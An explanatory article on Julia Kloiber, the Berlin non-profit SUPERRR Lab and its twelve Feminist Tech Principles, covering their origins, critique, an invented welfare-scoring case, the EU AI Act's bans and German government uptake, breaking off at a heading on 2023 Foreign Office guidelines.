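# Julia Kloiber, SUPERRR Lab and the Feminist Tech Principles

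## Julia Kloiber and the founding of SUPERRR Lab, up to 2021

Julia Kloiber and Elisa Lindinger founded SUPERRR Lab, a feminist non-profit in Berlin that works on technology policy, in 2019 and run it together. SUPERRR does research, supports fellows, holds workshops and lobbies the German parliament and government. In 2022 it published the Feminist Tech Principles, twelve guidelines for people who make technology or write policy about it. In BMZ Digital's *5 Questions for…Elisa Lindinger, Co-Founder SUPERRR Lab*, Lindinger defined a feminist approach as "reducing injustices and redistributing power", which covers more than the position of women.

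SUPERRR Lab's central claim is that digital policy is social policy. Its *Feminist Tech Policy* argues that digital policy deals with accessibility, participation, sustainability and equity, and so should start from the groups that digitisation harms most. In the Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Society as a whole will benefit from feminist digital politics*, Ellen Ehmke gave the example of the need to decide who gets what kind of access to public services.

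Kloiber has been well placed to press that point on officials. She has sat on the advisory boards for Germany's national Digital Strategy and the federal digital service unit, according to PublicSpaces' *Julia Kloiber*. SUPERRR Lab's *Julia Kloiber* also lists advisory seats at Wikimedia's German open-science programme and the Postcode Lottery. She has written a monthly column for the German edition of MIT Technology Review, according to Ars Electronica's *Julia Kloiber*.

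### Open data and public money, 2014 to 2019

Kloiber came to this work through open data. In 2014 she co-founded Code for Germany, modelled on Code for America, as a project of the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, an association that promotes open data and transparent government. Volunteers met in local groups called OK Labs. According to Code for Germany, they built applications and visualisations with data about their own towns, which encouraged the release of more data. Kloiber helped the network grow to more than 1,000 volunteers in 25 cities, by the count in *Let's talk about #CASH* (2023), a profile from the Berlin digital conference re:publica.

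Code for Germany rested on the idea that information changes the relation between citizens and the state. The Open Knowledge Foundation wanted a government that was "open, transparent and accountable". Kloiber has never dropped that aim, but she later came to think it was too small, because people can have every data set a city owns and still have no say in what the city buys or builds.

In 2016, Kloiber co-founded the Prototype Fund, Germany's first public fund for open-source software, whose code anyone may read, reuse and change. The research ministry financed it, and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany ran it. It launched with 1.2 million euros to spend over three years on digital tools for citizens and applications that help people handle data sensibly (Prototype Fund, 2016). Most innovation funding goes to companies or research institutes, but Schmidt (2020) reported in *Prototype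 Fund in Interview* that this fund took applications from individuals and small teams, including hackers and data journalists.

Each grant ran for six months and funded an idea up to a first working version. The fund supported 387 projects in 16 rounds over eight years, with at most 47,500 euros for each, according to *Small seeds*, a talk two of its staff gave at FOSDEM in 2025. At that maximum, the original 1.2 million euros would have covered about 25 projects, roughly one round, so the ministry must have put in far more than it first promised. The scheme is still open. According to NRW.BANK's summary of the current terms, a project can get up to 50,000 euros and a team up to 100,000, and there is now an optional second phase of four months.

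The fund matters to Kloiber's later argument because it gave her a working example of a state paying for software because the public could use it, with no investor to satisfy. It also put her in daily contact with the stories that governments tell about innovation. In *Open Prototype Fund*, Meyer wrote that the founding team, which included Kloiber and Lindinger, aimed to break down "existing structures and narratives in the field of innovation funding". Yet the fund's own support lasted six months, enough to produce a prototype but not to cover the years of fixing bugs and answering users that come afterwards. SUPERRR later made that maintenance work one of its principles.

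Kloiber spent 2018 and 2019 as a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. She used the time to ask how technologies and policies would have to change to help with future problems, and Mozilla (2018) listed "new narratives" among her planned outputs. According to the same announcement, Superrr already existed as an international community of women in the arts, science, technology, journalism and activism. Kloiber had started it out of frustration at how few women held leading positions in tech.

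### SUPERRR Lab and how it works

In 2019 that community gained a non-profit limited company, run by Kloiber and Lindinger. It took a little while to settle what kind of organisation it would be. re:publica's *Julia Kloiber*, a speaker biography from that year, describes it as "a feminist think tank and consultancy". Its founding purpose, as SUPERRR restated it in its 2025 activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht für das Jahr 2025*, was to research, test and spread the means for a just digital transformation. The report names the basis for such a transformation as open digital infrastructure and free access to knowledge, both close to Code for Germany's aims, and digital participation.

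Nandita Vasanta, a project lead at SUPERRR, pointed out in *SUPERRR LAB* that digital civil society already had plenty of watchdogs and advocacy groups drawing attention to problems. SUPERRR chose to work on what people might want instead. Its early output included a handbook on digital infrastructure for the COVID-19 pandemic, a brochure of demands and visions of the future from German digital civil society, and the magazine *DING*, which it published starting with the third issue in December 2020. In autumn 2021 it began working with the federal justice ministry on designing digital public spaces.

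The clearest example of the method is The New New, a fellowship that SUPERRR launched with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation. Applicants had until 6 January 2021 to propose an artwork, a story, a concept or a digital tool that pictured a fairer digital future. They did not need a full project plan or a budget. The fellowship offered each fellow about 6,000 euros and coaching over six months, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The New New*. Twelve projects from nine European countries were selected, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Digital future for everyone*. One group designed voice assistants that avoid gender stereotypes. In Paris, young people from the banlieues, the city's poorer suburbs, used the video game Minecraft to rebuild their neighbourhoods as they would like them to be. Another project, HammamRadio, gave Arabic-speaking LGBTQ+ people a safe place to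 talk about feminism and taboo subjects.

The New New fellowship programme is hard to judge. The organisers said at the start that they wanted no quick fixes and that "processes are as important as outcomes", which is honest but leaves an outsider with little to check. A Prototype Fund grant ends with software that either works or doesn't, while a New New fellowship provides about an eighth of the money and ends with an idea that may or may not reach anyone who makes decisions.

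SUPERRR has responded to that difficulty by bringing the relevant people together. In 2022 it held the first Digital Futures Gathering with Aspiration, a non-profit that supports activists with technology. More than 50 researchers and activists met in Berlin for two days to imagine just digital futures and plan towards them. The 2025 edition dealt with digital violence, and the guests included people who work in women's shelters and on helplines. At a workshop that year, participants made screenshots from an imagined future on their own phones to work out which political conditions they wanted and how to get closer to them. In Publix's *Meet the residents*, Kloiber talks about training an "imagination muscle".

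Ordinary lobbying goes on beside this. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), SUPERRR's entry in the German parliament's register of interest groups, puts its lobbying costs for 2025 at between 60,000 and 70,000 euros, with the equivalent of one full-time post. The same entry gives its main funders for that year:

| Funder | Amount in 2025 (euros) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
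| Luminate | 220,000–230,000 | Core funding, futures work and policy |
| Federal environment ministry | 140,000–150,000 | A project on digital fairness for consumers |
| Stiftung Mercator | 130,000–140,000 | Core funding, foresight for civil society |
| Oak Foundation | 120,000–130,000 | Support for groups working on digital violence |
| Ford Foundation | 110,000–120,000 | Core funding, policy and futures work |
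| Open Society Foundations | 70,000–80,000 | Core funding, networks and advocacy |

The five private foundations supplied about four fifths of the roughly 835,000 euros that SUPERRR received in donations. Much of this is core funding, which a group can spend as it sees fit, and this probably explains how SUPERRR can afford work with no obvious deliverable. Luminate has also stated its own interest in "replacing innovation narratives with sustainability, equity and inclusion". Luminate alone gave more than a quarter of the donations, so a change in its strategy would hurt SUPERRR. However, the Ford Foundation has committed a further 250,000 dollars for 2026 and 2027 (*Superrr Lab SL gGmbH*).

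### The argument about growth, rights and power

Open Future's *Developing, maintaining and caring for new structures* (2022), the write-up of a conversation with Kloiber soon after the principles came out, gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind the work. It begins with the complaint that digital policymaking often has fostering innovation as its only goal and is justified by stories about growth and wealth. Someone who thinks of digital change as a social matter first would ask other questions, such as who gains from a system and who has to live with it.

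Kloiber is not against regulating technology, but she objects that attempts to do so often describe harm as something that happens to individuals, and then defend individual rights. This makes it difficult to deal with technology's effects on society as a whole, good or bad, and tends to leave the structure of power unchanged. For example, when software sorts job applications, a rejected applicant may have a right to object, but has to know that the software was involved. SUPERRR observed in *Rebooting* (Winchell, 2023) that people affected by algorithms in recruiting, courts and asylum procedures often have no idea. Even if the applicant finds out, complains and wins, only one decision changes. The employer still chooses the software, the vendor still chooses how it ranks people, and the next applicant has to begin the process again.

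Kloiber argued that the promoters of innovation and the defenders of rights both overlooked power, and she turned to feminism because feminists had long experience in analysing it. She considered equal access to power as important as equal access to knowledge, the old goal of the open movement she came from.

The opening premise is too sweeping, at least for Brussels. The launch text for The New New credits the European Union with wanting human-centred and trustworthy AI, but faults it for being "more reactive than proactive". That criticises the EU for lacking direction rather than for worshipping growth. The point about individual rights holds up better, though SUPERRR often relies on rights in its own work. Two of the three legislative matters in its register entry are about safeguarding fundamental rights, one in the use of patients' health data and the other against a package of security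 and asylum laws that SUPERRR wanted parliament to reject outright. Lindinger also insists that discrimination by an AI system is a breach of fundamental rights and should be called one. Her proposals suggest how the two views fit together. Because people who face discrimination have less time and money to enforce their rights, she wants interest groups to be able to take up objections for them.

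Kloiber argues for visions of the future because she finds public debate about technology "very much stuck in the here and now", as she told Open Future, citing a billionaire's takeover of Twitter. Groups that follow the news cycle spend their effort on preventing the latest harm. Kloiber thinks this is necessary but insufficient, because a group that only objects must wait for a company or ministry to propose something, and by then the direction has already been chosen. A picture of something better also gives people a reason to join. When The New New began, she had said that visions did exist, but that decision-makers, civil society and artists lacked "targeted exchange" about them. By 2022 she went further and wondered aloud whether new tech companies, built from scratch on other values, might be needed. She had in mind people like the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who tried to change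 a corporation from the inside and ended up starting her own organisation.

"Intersectional" is one of two words that are central to SUPERRR's writing. It describes a way of looking at how several kinds of disadvantage combine in one person's life. For example, a blind woman who has just arrived in Germany may have to apply for a benefit online. One office makes the form work with screen readers, but only in German. Another office translates it, but as an image that her screen reader cannot read. Each office has solved a problem, but she still can't apply. Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, trace this way of thinking to feminists of colour, especially Black feminists in the United States, and the term itself to Kimberlé Crenshaw.

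"Care" means the work of maintaining systems and looking after people, and SUPERRR wants policy to value it at least as highly as innovation. For example, a town funds innovation without care if it pays for a new appointments app but has no money left for security updates or for a clerk to help residents who get stuck. SUPERRR contrasted care with "innovation and efficiency at all costs" and asked whether making something new is always necessary. The two people behind this question had helped run a fund for prototypes.

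### Earlier feminist frameworks

Much of this was in circulation before SUPERRR existed. In April 2014 the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of groups working on internet rights, gathered about 50 activists in Malaysia. The meeting produced 15 feminist principles of the internet, which APC published. A second meeting revised the list in July 2015, and a version with 17 principles went online in August 2016, according to the project's page, Feminist Principles of the Internet. That month "nettime's token feminist" (2016) posted the full text to a mailing list about net culture under the title *Feminist Principles of the Internet*.

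The 17 principles already question the "capitalist logic that drives technology" towards profit and corporate control, and call for economies of cooperation, commons and environmental sustainability instead. They also call for more feminists and queer people to help make decisions about the internet, and for consent to shape platforms' design and terms of service. They contain much of what Kloiber told Open Future, but with a different emphasis. The activists wrote mainly for women's movements and gave much of their space to sexual expression, pornography, anonymity and online violence.

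*Data Feminism*, a book by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, came out in March 2020 and applied similar ideas to data science. The first two of its seven principles are to examine power and to challenge it. The others ask people who work with data to rethink binaries and hierarchies, take emotion and the body seriously, consider context, embrace pluralism and show the labour that data work hides. Examining power means asking who is missing from a field, who sets its questions and whom it studies. Klein and D'Ignazio later gave the example of rented housing, where landlords can buy automated scores built on eviction records, arrest records and credit histories. Tenants have no comparable way to look up how often a landlord has evicted people unfairly, and challenging power would mean building them a tool to do so.

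Klein and D'Ignazio hoped policymakers would be among their readers, but the book is mainly a guide to working with data, and SUPERRR still had plenty to do on legislation and public spending. When the two scholars adapted their list to AI in 2024, they proposed adding environmental impact and consent. The activists' internet principles had already covered both by 2016, and SUPERRR's principles had covered them in 2022.

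## The twelve Feminist Tech Principles of 2022

SUPERRR published its twelve principles as "Iteration 1", a version it expected to revise. By May 2022, Kloiber was presenting them to other organisations. Nushin Yazdani, a designer who researches AI, managed the project. She began by asking what would have to change for everyone to feel comfortable on the internet, according to *Visions for an Equitable Digital Future* (Wolfangel, 2022), an article for the Robert Bosch Stiftung, which funded the work. Yazdani, Kloiber, Lindinger and their colleague Ouassima Laabich-Mansour developed the text through several workshops. In all, 25 people took part, some from marginalised groups.

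SUPERRR Lab's *The Contributors* gives biographies of 24 people from outside the organisation. Eight named Berlin as a home, while others worked as far away as Lahore and southern Africa. SUPERRR counted policymakers among them, but the closest to that description were Felix Reda, who had left the European Parliament in 2019, and Laurence Meyer, a former assistant in the French parliament. Nobody listed a current job in a ministry or a city administration. Kloiber complained to Wolfangel that only "a handful of policymakers" were in contact with marginalised groups, but her own drafting group also included few policymakers.

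Each principle has a short statement from SUPERRR, a commentary by one or two contributors and an example of good practice. The commentaries are often more radical than the statements. SUPERRR sorted the principles into four levels (global, societal, interpersonal and the self), which it took from Valerie Hannon's work on how schools can help people thrive. The principles came with six essays about fairer technological futures and a deck of cards to print at home. SUPERRR Lab's *The Feminist Tech Card Deck* explains that the cards have quotations and questions for players to discuss, and that some are blank so that players can add their own principles.

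### Global

The first principle is "Climate action and social equity are interlinked". SUPERRR claims that no technical solution is neutral, because somebody has chosen what it should optimise. A delivery firm can set its software to minimise the minutes per parcel, the fuel or the hours that drivers wait unpaid, and the drivers have to work under whichever it chooses. SUPERRR adds that in the present economy a few people get the gains, while everyone else and the planet bear the harm. Jansen and Thorne, in *Climate action and social equity are interlinked*, objected that public debate is mostly about how technology can help with the climate, for instance through more efficient data centres. This obscures the minerals, water, land and electricity that technology consumes. Under the principle, people should question what a system optimises, but nobody is required to change it.

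"Equity and visibility along the supply chain" is more demanding. SUPERRR wants companies to reveal their supply chains, end exploitative working conditions and share profits fairly with everyone along the chain. Reis's *Equity and visibility along the supply chain* includes gig workers without a minimum wage, miners in unsafe pits and people who do "ghost work", the badly paid piecework behind digital systems that consumers never see. SUPERRR gives no figures for its statement that such labour "often amounts to modern slavery", which also combines problems that need different remedies, such as forced labour in mines and low piece rates for labelling pictures.

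Reis's example of good practice is Fairwork, a University of Oxford project that scores digital platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Fairwork makes working conditions visible, but a platform could earn full marks and still keep all its profits, so the example falls well short of the demand.

The remaining global principle, "Sustain, maintain and share", concerns short innovation cycles, which SUPERRR considers incompatible with the planet's limits. SUPERRR wants things to last, and it wants more value placed on maintenance and on interoperability, the ability of products from different makers to work together. The good example is the Restart Project in London, whose events teach people to repair their own phones and toasters. *Sustain, maintain and share*, by Jansen and Thorne, applies the same idea to software. The internet depends on free public code,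 and Jansen and Thorne ask who profits from the unseen labour of repairing it.

### Societal

SUPERRR makes its broadest claims under "Healing and empowerment over profit maximisation and tech-solutionism". Tech-solutionism is the belief that every social problem has a technical fix. SUPERRR holds that governments' algorithmic decision systems hide and reinforce injustice, that social networks make money from trauma and hate speech, and that digital technologies "surveil, control and radicalise their users". It wants technology to serve the needs of communities before profit. In a text of the same title, Laurence Meyer described racism, patriarchy and poverty as public health issues because they produce trauma and early death, and asked whether people need technology at all to learn to care for one another. A designer working from a checklist would never reach that question, because the checklist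 starts once there is a product. But the principle is one-sided, and SUPERRR itself told Winchell that technology helps many marginalised people find each other and join forces.

The principle "Accessibility, equitable participation and representation" starts from the claim that accessibility is a human right. Kloiber told Open Future that people too often reduce it to a checklist when they design a web page. SUPERRR wants marginalised groups to take an active part at every stage of design and policy, so that the work is done "with" them and not "for" them. In *Accessibility, equitable participation and representation*, Chair suggested using the principle to test whether, and to what extent, certain groups took part in making a policy.

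Inclusion here means a share in decisions rather than recruitment. Völkle and Lindinger (2023) did not regard campaigns to bring more women into tech as feminist. They argued that such campaigns mostly aim to relieve a shortage of programmers and do not address the causes of inequality.

The strictest principle is "No to progress at any cost". SUPERRR states that some technologies are "simply too harmful to be deployed in the first place". It calls for red lines, more research on how new technologies harm communities at the margins, and processes for feedback, evaluation and veto. Chander, in *No to progress at any cost*, went further, claiming a right to "review, revoke and refuse". She argued that technology for policing, mass surveillance and border enforcement will always harm migrants, disabled people, women, queer and trans people and racialised people, because the institutions that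 use it already harm them.

If Chander is right about those institutions, a more accurate tool only makes them better at doing harm, and no audit can help. Someone who thinks the police also protect marginalised people will not accept this. For example, a woman whose former partner has hidden a tracker in her car may want the police to have good forensic software.

In "Name, acknowledge and share", SUPERRR asks for credit for the work and ideas on which new technology builds. Ober argued in *Name, acknowledge and share* that the usual history of technology makes white male scientists and billionaires highly visible and leaves out other contributors.

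"Publicly-financed software should be open source" is the easiest principle to turn into a rule. In *Publicly-financed software should be open source*, Reda described how a public office that buys closed software comes to depend on the vendor, which gives the vendor an advantage over newcomers in the next tender. With open code, any firm can take over the work. Reda also complained that the new public funds for open technology mostly pay for innovation and too seldom for maintenance. He compared this to governments' neglect of care work, and wanted new funding for the people who maintain code libraries, servers and security tools.

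The principles thus give care a budget line but are much vaguer about accountability. In SUPERRR Lab's *The Feminist Tech Principles, Iteration 1*, the statements of eleven of the twelve principles use the word "must", usually without specifying who must act. The exception is the principle on public software, which assigns the duty to public funders.

### Interpersonal and the self

The principle "Creating safer spaces online is an ongoing relational negotiation process" calls for technology that counters hate speech and disinformation. SUPERRR wants to require "trauma-informed" ways of reporting abuse, which take account of what survivors of violence have been through. In a piece with the same title, Dad pointed out that women face harassment and threats online, and that in some countries merely owning a phone can expose a woman to violence from her family. Her organisation in Lahore runs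 a helpline that offers legal advice, digital security support and mental health assistance. Chayn, a survivor-led non-profit, puts exit buttons on its services as a safety feature.

Under "Design for informed consent", SUPERRR counts consent as valid only if it is voluntary, informed and reversible. Silvestrini and Alexander Naidoo explained in *Design for informed consent* that people need a genuine choice, enough information to make it, and the ability to withdraw at any time. For example, a period-tracking app might ask to share a user's data with advertisers. Her consent is not voluntary if the app locks out anyone who refuses, not informed if the advertisers' names are buried deep in the terms, and hardly reversible if the advertisers keep their copies after she changes her mind.

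The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains all three conditions. Silvestrini and Alexander Naidoo's complaint about a "rigid, inflexible and shallow" understanding of consent is better read as a criticism of how companies apply the law. Kloiber adds a connection between consent about data and consent about bodies and sex. In Open Future's paraphrase, the point of consent is "having real agency". Under a protective reading, the app's user gets a clear warning and a button to refuse, whereas agency means she can keep using the tracker on her own terms and change those terms later.

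SUPERRR also says that individuals should not have to be responsible for every decision, and asks for strong policies to protect the privacy of groups. Kloiber gave Wolfangel the example of Facebook, which has profiles of people without accounts because it tracks them through their friends. The GDPR protects anyone whom the data can identify, not only direct users, as Wolfangel's article wrongly claims. But the Facebook example still shows the limit of consent, because a friend who clicks "accept" cannot consent for somebody else. This is why Kloiber wanted a risk assessment for society as a whole.

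Two principles are at the level of the self. "Your (digital) identity is yours to define" rests on the claim that identities change while databases fix them. In a text of the same name, Rincón traced categories such as race and gender in technical systems to statistical standards with colonial histories. Rincón wanted people to be able to contest a category, correct or delete their data, and decline to take part. In Rincón's view, adding more categories to choose from would not be enough and could even lead to closer surveillance.

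Under the principle "Privacy by default, not surveillance", everyone should be able to decide how, why, when and for how long others use their data. In a text of the same name, Stefflbauer objected to "personas", the simplified profiles that companies build to sort people and make money from them. Some people accept such profiling in return for a good book recommendation, but Stefflbauer, who is Black, an immigrant and a parent, described a one-dimensional persona that follows her around the internet and reinforces the stereotypes she meets outside it. The principle is in some tension with the demand for safer spaces, because a platform that looks for threats in private messages has to scan everyone's messages.

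### A city checks its welfare claims

An invented case, to which at least seven of the principles apply, shows how they might work in an office. A city pays housing benefit to 10,000 households, and 200 of the claims are fraudulent. A company offers software that scores every claim so that staff can check the 500 highest-scoring ones. In a trial, 100 of those 500 prove fraudulent. A random check of 500 claims would find about ten, so the software looks ten times better.

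| Principle | What the city would have to do |
|---|---|
| Climate action and social equity | Justify optimising for fraud, when the same data might help to find households that never claimed what they were due |
| Accessibility and participation | Involve claimants before it invites bids, and through to the evaluation |
| No to progress at any cost | Research the harm to marginalised claimants, and set up feedback, evaluation and a veto |
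| Publicly-financed software | Publish the code if public money pays for it, and budget for maintenance |
| Informed consent | Let claimants refuse scoring without losing the benefit |
| Digital identity | Let claimants see and contest the categories that the software puts them in |
| Privacy by default | Let claimants decide how long, and for what purposes, the city uses their data |

The principle of consent is hard to apply to software that looks for housing benefit fraud. Silvestrini and Alexander Naidoo cite the Consentful Tech Project, which does not count data as freely given if people hand it over to get a service they need. Housing benefit is such a service. If claimants can refuse, the people committing fraud will refuse first and the software becomes useless. If claimants cannot refuse, the city has to rely on a law instead of consent. SUPERRR's call for strong policies is compatible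 with such a law, but does not specify which uses it should allow.

SUPERRR also doesn't say who would hold the veto. It could be a council of claimants, the elected city council or an independent regulator. Chander speaks of "our right" to refuse, but the groups she has in mind may disagree with each other. An association of migrants might want to stop the software while a group of disabled claimants accepts it because its members would face fewer checks. A veto would also cost more two years after the purchase than before it, because the city would have to break a contract.

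The trial also raises the question of how to measure harm. It sent letters to 400 honest households and delayed their money. Suppose that 240 of them include a parent born abroad, although such households make up only 3,000 of the 10,000 and cheat no more often than the rest. An honest household with a parent born abroad would have about an 8 per cent chance of a needless check, against a little over 2 per cent for any other honest household. Random checks would have affected more honest households, about 490, but all would have faced the same 5 per cent risk. The software does less harm in total but distributes it less fairly. SUPERRR's emphasis on communities at the margins suggests that the distribution should weigh more, but it gives no threshold at which a bad distribution becomes a red line.

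The city needed records of where people were born to find the disparity, but Rincón wants people to be free to decline such categories. Publishing the code raises a similar problem because it would let a claimant's adviser look for unfair rules but also show a fraudster which answers to avoid. SUPERRR does not say which principles take priority when they conflict.

### Red lines in the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in the text adopted in 2024, bans eight practices:

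- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect
- social scoring, where data from one part of life leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
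- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and imminent terrorist threats

The European Commission had proposed a list of bans in April 2021, before SUPERRR published its principles, so the resemblance is not evidence that the principles influenced the Act. The Act is also far more specific. SUPERRR demands red lines but names no technology that should be banned, and Chander's commentary names whole fields of use. The Act permits much of what Chander rejects. It classes many systems for policing and border control as "high-risk", so authorities may use them under certain conditions, and it exempts national security altogether.

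The city's software may count as banned social scoring if it scores a family by its social media posts or a spouse's nationality. If it only compares declared income with tax records, it is more likely to be a high-risk system. The city would then have to carry out its own assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Act does provide for some feedback and evaluation, because claimants could complain to an authority and the Commission has to review the list of bans every year, but it gives the people affected no veto.

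### Reception

Artists and designers took up the principles. HOLO's *AI Anarchies*, a magazine's record of an autumn school, describes a workshop that Kloiber ran with her colleague Quincey Stumptner. Four groups drew cards from the deck, interviewed each other about their values while making friendship bracelets, and then built a future around one value and one principle. One group invented the Papaya Republic, a Colombia of the year 3000 where the economy no longer grows and citizens may take one long-distance flight every five years. What Design Can Do's *12 principles for a feminist internet* recommended the list as "a must-read" for companies, governments and individuals. Science Gallery London's *Feminist Tech Card Deck* presents the deck in SUPERRR's own words. Research on how African feminists might resist harmful data practices also uses the privacy principle, alongside the activists'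 internet principles of 2016.

These responses are friendly and contain little criticism. HOLO comes closest, concluding that whoever asks a question also sets the terms for thinking about it, so feminist organisers might do better to let people come up with their own questions. The blank cards partly allow this. SUPERRR had also conceded that the principles were "only a snapshot" by a particular set of people. It invited criticism and planned to take comments in a public repository.

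Openness and refusal conflict, and the principles do not resolve this. The objection is more serious than the earlier ones, and neither HOLO nor What Design Can Do raised it. Reda praised open technology because anyone can build on it without permission. Open-source licences do not let authors exclude particular uses, so a border agency may adapt publicly funded code for the purposes Chander wants to forbid. SUPERRR could accept that risk, or it could ask public funders for licences that restrict harmful uses, though these would no longer be open source in the usual sense.

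The principles were not meant to be complete. SUPERRR Lab's *Towards a Feminist Tech Policy* (2022) presents them and the cards as the first step towards a policy that officials and non-profits could use. By April 2023 SUPERRR had a framework for feminist digital policy, which it attached to *Future-proofing the Digital Transformation* (2023), its submission to the United Nations' talks on a Global Digital Compact.

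## Feminist tech policy in German government, 2022 to 2025

Before the first Feminist Foreign Policy Summit on 13 April 2022, SUPERRR co-hosted an online discussion about what a feminist digital policy might look like. Feminist foreign policy commits a government to pursuing equal rights, representation and resources in its dealings with other countries. Kloiber spoke with Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, and Nakeema Stefflbauer, founder of FrauenLoop and author of the commentary on SUPERRR's privacy principle. EDRi's *FFP Summit Side Event* announced that they would discuss what digital policy could learn from how governments had adopted feminist foreign policy. The hosts complained that ideas from "conservative, economically liberal politics and the business sector" still dominated digital policy.

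Feminist foreign policy was an attractive model because it had spread quickly. Sweden's foreign minister, Margot Wallström, presented the first national version in October 2014. *Feministische Außenpolitik der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2025), a survey by the Bundestag's research service, reports that Germany's Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats included the idea in their 2021 coalition agreement. The agreement also promised better digital participation for everyone, but did not mention feminist digital policy.

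### One sentence in the Digital Strategy

The term "feminist digital policy" reached federal policy in August 2022, in the German government's *Digitalstrategie* (2022), its plan for digital policy up to 2025. In one sentence, the government promised to pay more attention to "power structures in digital change" and to engage intensively with "new perspectives and approaches such as feminist digital policy", in order to better understand the risks and dangers of the digital transformation.

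This commits officials to study an idea, which they could do without changing any law or contract. The sentence comes in a chapter mostly about consumer protection, just before a promise to monitor the data market. Every chapter ends with results by which the government wanted people to judge it in 2025. This chapter lists only one, setting up or expanding advice centres on AI, so nobody could have checked whether the ministries had engaged "intensively" with feminism. The chapter on participation and equality sets a much firmer target, that 10 per cent of families and expectant parents should use new digital assistants.

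The rest of the strategy partly supports Kloiber's complaint about stories of growth. The government wanted Germany to set the international pace for innovation and growth, and to climb from 13th place into the top ten of the EU's Digital Economy and Society Index. But it also planned to promote open-source software, ban social scoring and pass a law against digital violence. SUPERRR could welcome all three measures, although the government didn't describe them as feminist.

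### Seventeen questions from the AfD

The sentence drew the attention of the AfD, a far-right opposition party. Joana Cotar, Barbara Lenk, Eugen Schmidt and other AfD members of parliament sent the government 17 written questions. The digital ministry replied on 17 November 2022 in Bundestag paper 20/4518, the Bundesregierung's *Zu einer feministischen Digitalpolitik* (2022).

The AfD members did not state any objections, but some are easy to guess from their questions. They asked which empirical findings justified a feminist digital policy, how it would affect the competitiveness of German companies, and whether it could help detect "alleged" discrimination by AI. They also asked what a digital policy would look like if nobody called it feminist. This is a good question, though it may have been meant as mockery, because the label is useless if it adds nothing to ordinary good policy.

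The government gave no good answer when asked what it understood by feminist digital policy and whether it adopted such a policy as its own. It replied that digital policy "is always also social policy", which is SUPERRR's central claim almost word for word, but did not credit the idea to anyone. It added that people of every gender should have equal access to digital technology and an equal part in shaping it, and listed programmes to interest girls in science and programming. Völkle and Lindinger did not regard campaigns of that kind as feminist. The government came closest to a definition later in the paper, where it wrote that unregulated digitisation brings risks of discrimination and risks to freedom, privacy and health, and that feminist digital policy deals with these "among other things". Data protection work could be described in much the same way without reference to feminism.

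The government handled the question of power structures better. It interpreted the question as being about who can help shape the digital transformation, and cited its own equality report, which had found that digitisation entrenches existing inequalities unless someone actively shapes it. Kloiber would probably agree with both points.

The government's answers contained little practical detail. It planned no separate budget line for feminist digital policy in 2023. As evidence, it cited a study of the digital gender gap by Initiative D21 and research at the Weizenbaum Institute. When asked which other countries had such a policy, it referred to activities at EU level and didn't name a country.

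SUPERRR does not appear in the paper. When the AfD asked which civil society groups the government was talking to about feminist digital policy, the government named none. It said only that it would look into how to involve such groups while it developed a concept, and that the ministries had drafted the strategy among themselves. SUPERRR may well have helped bring the term into use in Berlin, but there is no documentary evidence that it contributed to the sentence.

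### Kloiber on the advisory board

Kloiber was one of 17 members of the board that advised the government on carrying out the strategy. The board was asked to follow 19 "lighthouse projects", which did not include feminist digital policy. Members chose particular projects, learned about them in ten meetings and gave feedback. To encourage frankness, everyone agreed not to report publicly on individual projects during the 2024 work programme. The board's final report, DigitalService's *Forderungen und Impulse für eine digitale Zukunft*, published in December 2024, lists Kloiber as a member but does not describe what each member did.

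The board wrote that the Digital Strategy was "not a real strategy" but a collection of more than 140 measures, which the ministries had put forward separately without deriving them from common goals. It found no clear definition of a lighthouse project and no criteria for choosing one. It recommended a single binding vision with measurable steps towards it, and a central body with its own budget and authority across ministries. It also wanted the government to involve outsiders while designing the next strategy.

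The board did not mention feminist digital policy, but its diagnosis fits the 2022 sentence well. A ministry could add an interesting idea to the list without a goal, funding or a measure of success, and the other ministries did not have to take it up.

The board found that officials usually get money to finish a digital product by a deadline and often neglect the cost of running it afterwards, so finished services go unused. This finding is close to what SUPERRR means by care, and Kloiber had known the problem since the Prototype Fund. But the board wrote the report with staff of DigitalService, the government's digital unit, and of the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Many of them must have seen abandoned software too, so it would be wrong to credit the finding to her or to feminism.

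### SUPERRR's tools for policymakers

While the ministries were still working out what the term meant, SUPERRR developed its own policy framework. According to its 2023 activity report (*Tätigkeitsbericht für das Jahr 2023*), it published case studies on feministtechpolicy.org throughout the year, and other non-profits and the media picked them up.

SUPERRR also worked on an intersectional form of technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society. This work led to the Policy Building Blocks, a guide in German and English to analysing digital policy plans, including their implications for social and global justice. SUPERRR wrote it mainly for people active in politics, but also for activists, researchers and non-profits, and released it under a licence that allows reuse.

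A good test case is the Digital Strategy's target of having at least 80 per cent of people with statutory health insurance use an electronic patient record by 2025. A patient with a sprained ankle and a patient with a psychiatric diagnosis count equally towards that target, but the second has far more to lose if the wrong person opens the file. If she also reads little German, she may not find the setting that hides the diagnosis. An intersectional assessment would start with her and might show that the government should fix the default settings before pursuing the target. It would not by itself settle how much delay is justified when other patients' doctors urgently need better records.

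The framework was more usable for officials than twelve principles, and SUPERRR had several chances to present it to them in 2023. In March, Lindinger travelled to the United Nations Commission on the Status of Women with the German civil society delegation and spoke in the plenary about gender-equitable technology. In June, Kloiber appeared before the Bundestag's digital committee as an expert on content moderators' working conditions. In November, she ran a workshop on digital futures at the government's Digital Summit. These invitations show that officials took SUPERRR's expertise seriously, though inviting someone takes a ministry little effort.

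### The Foreign Office guidelines of March 2023

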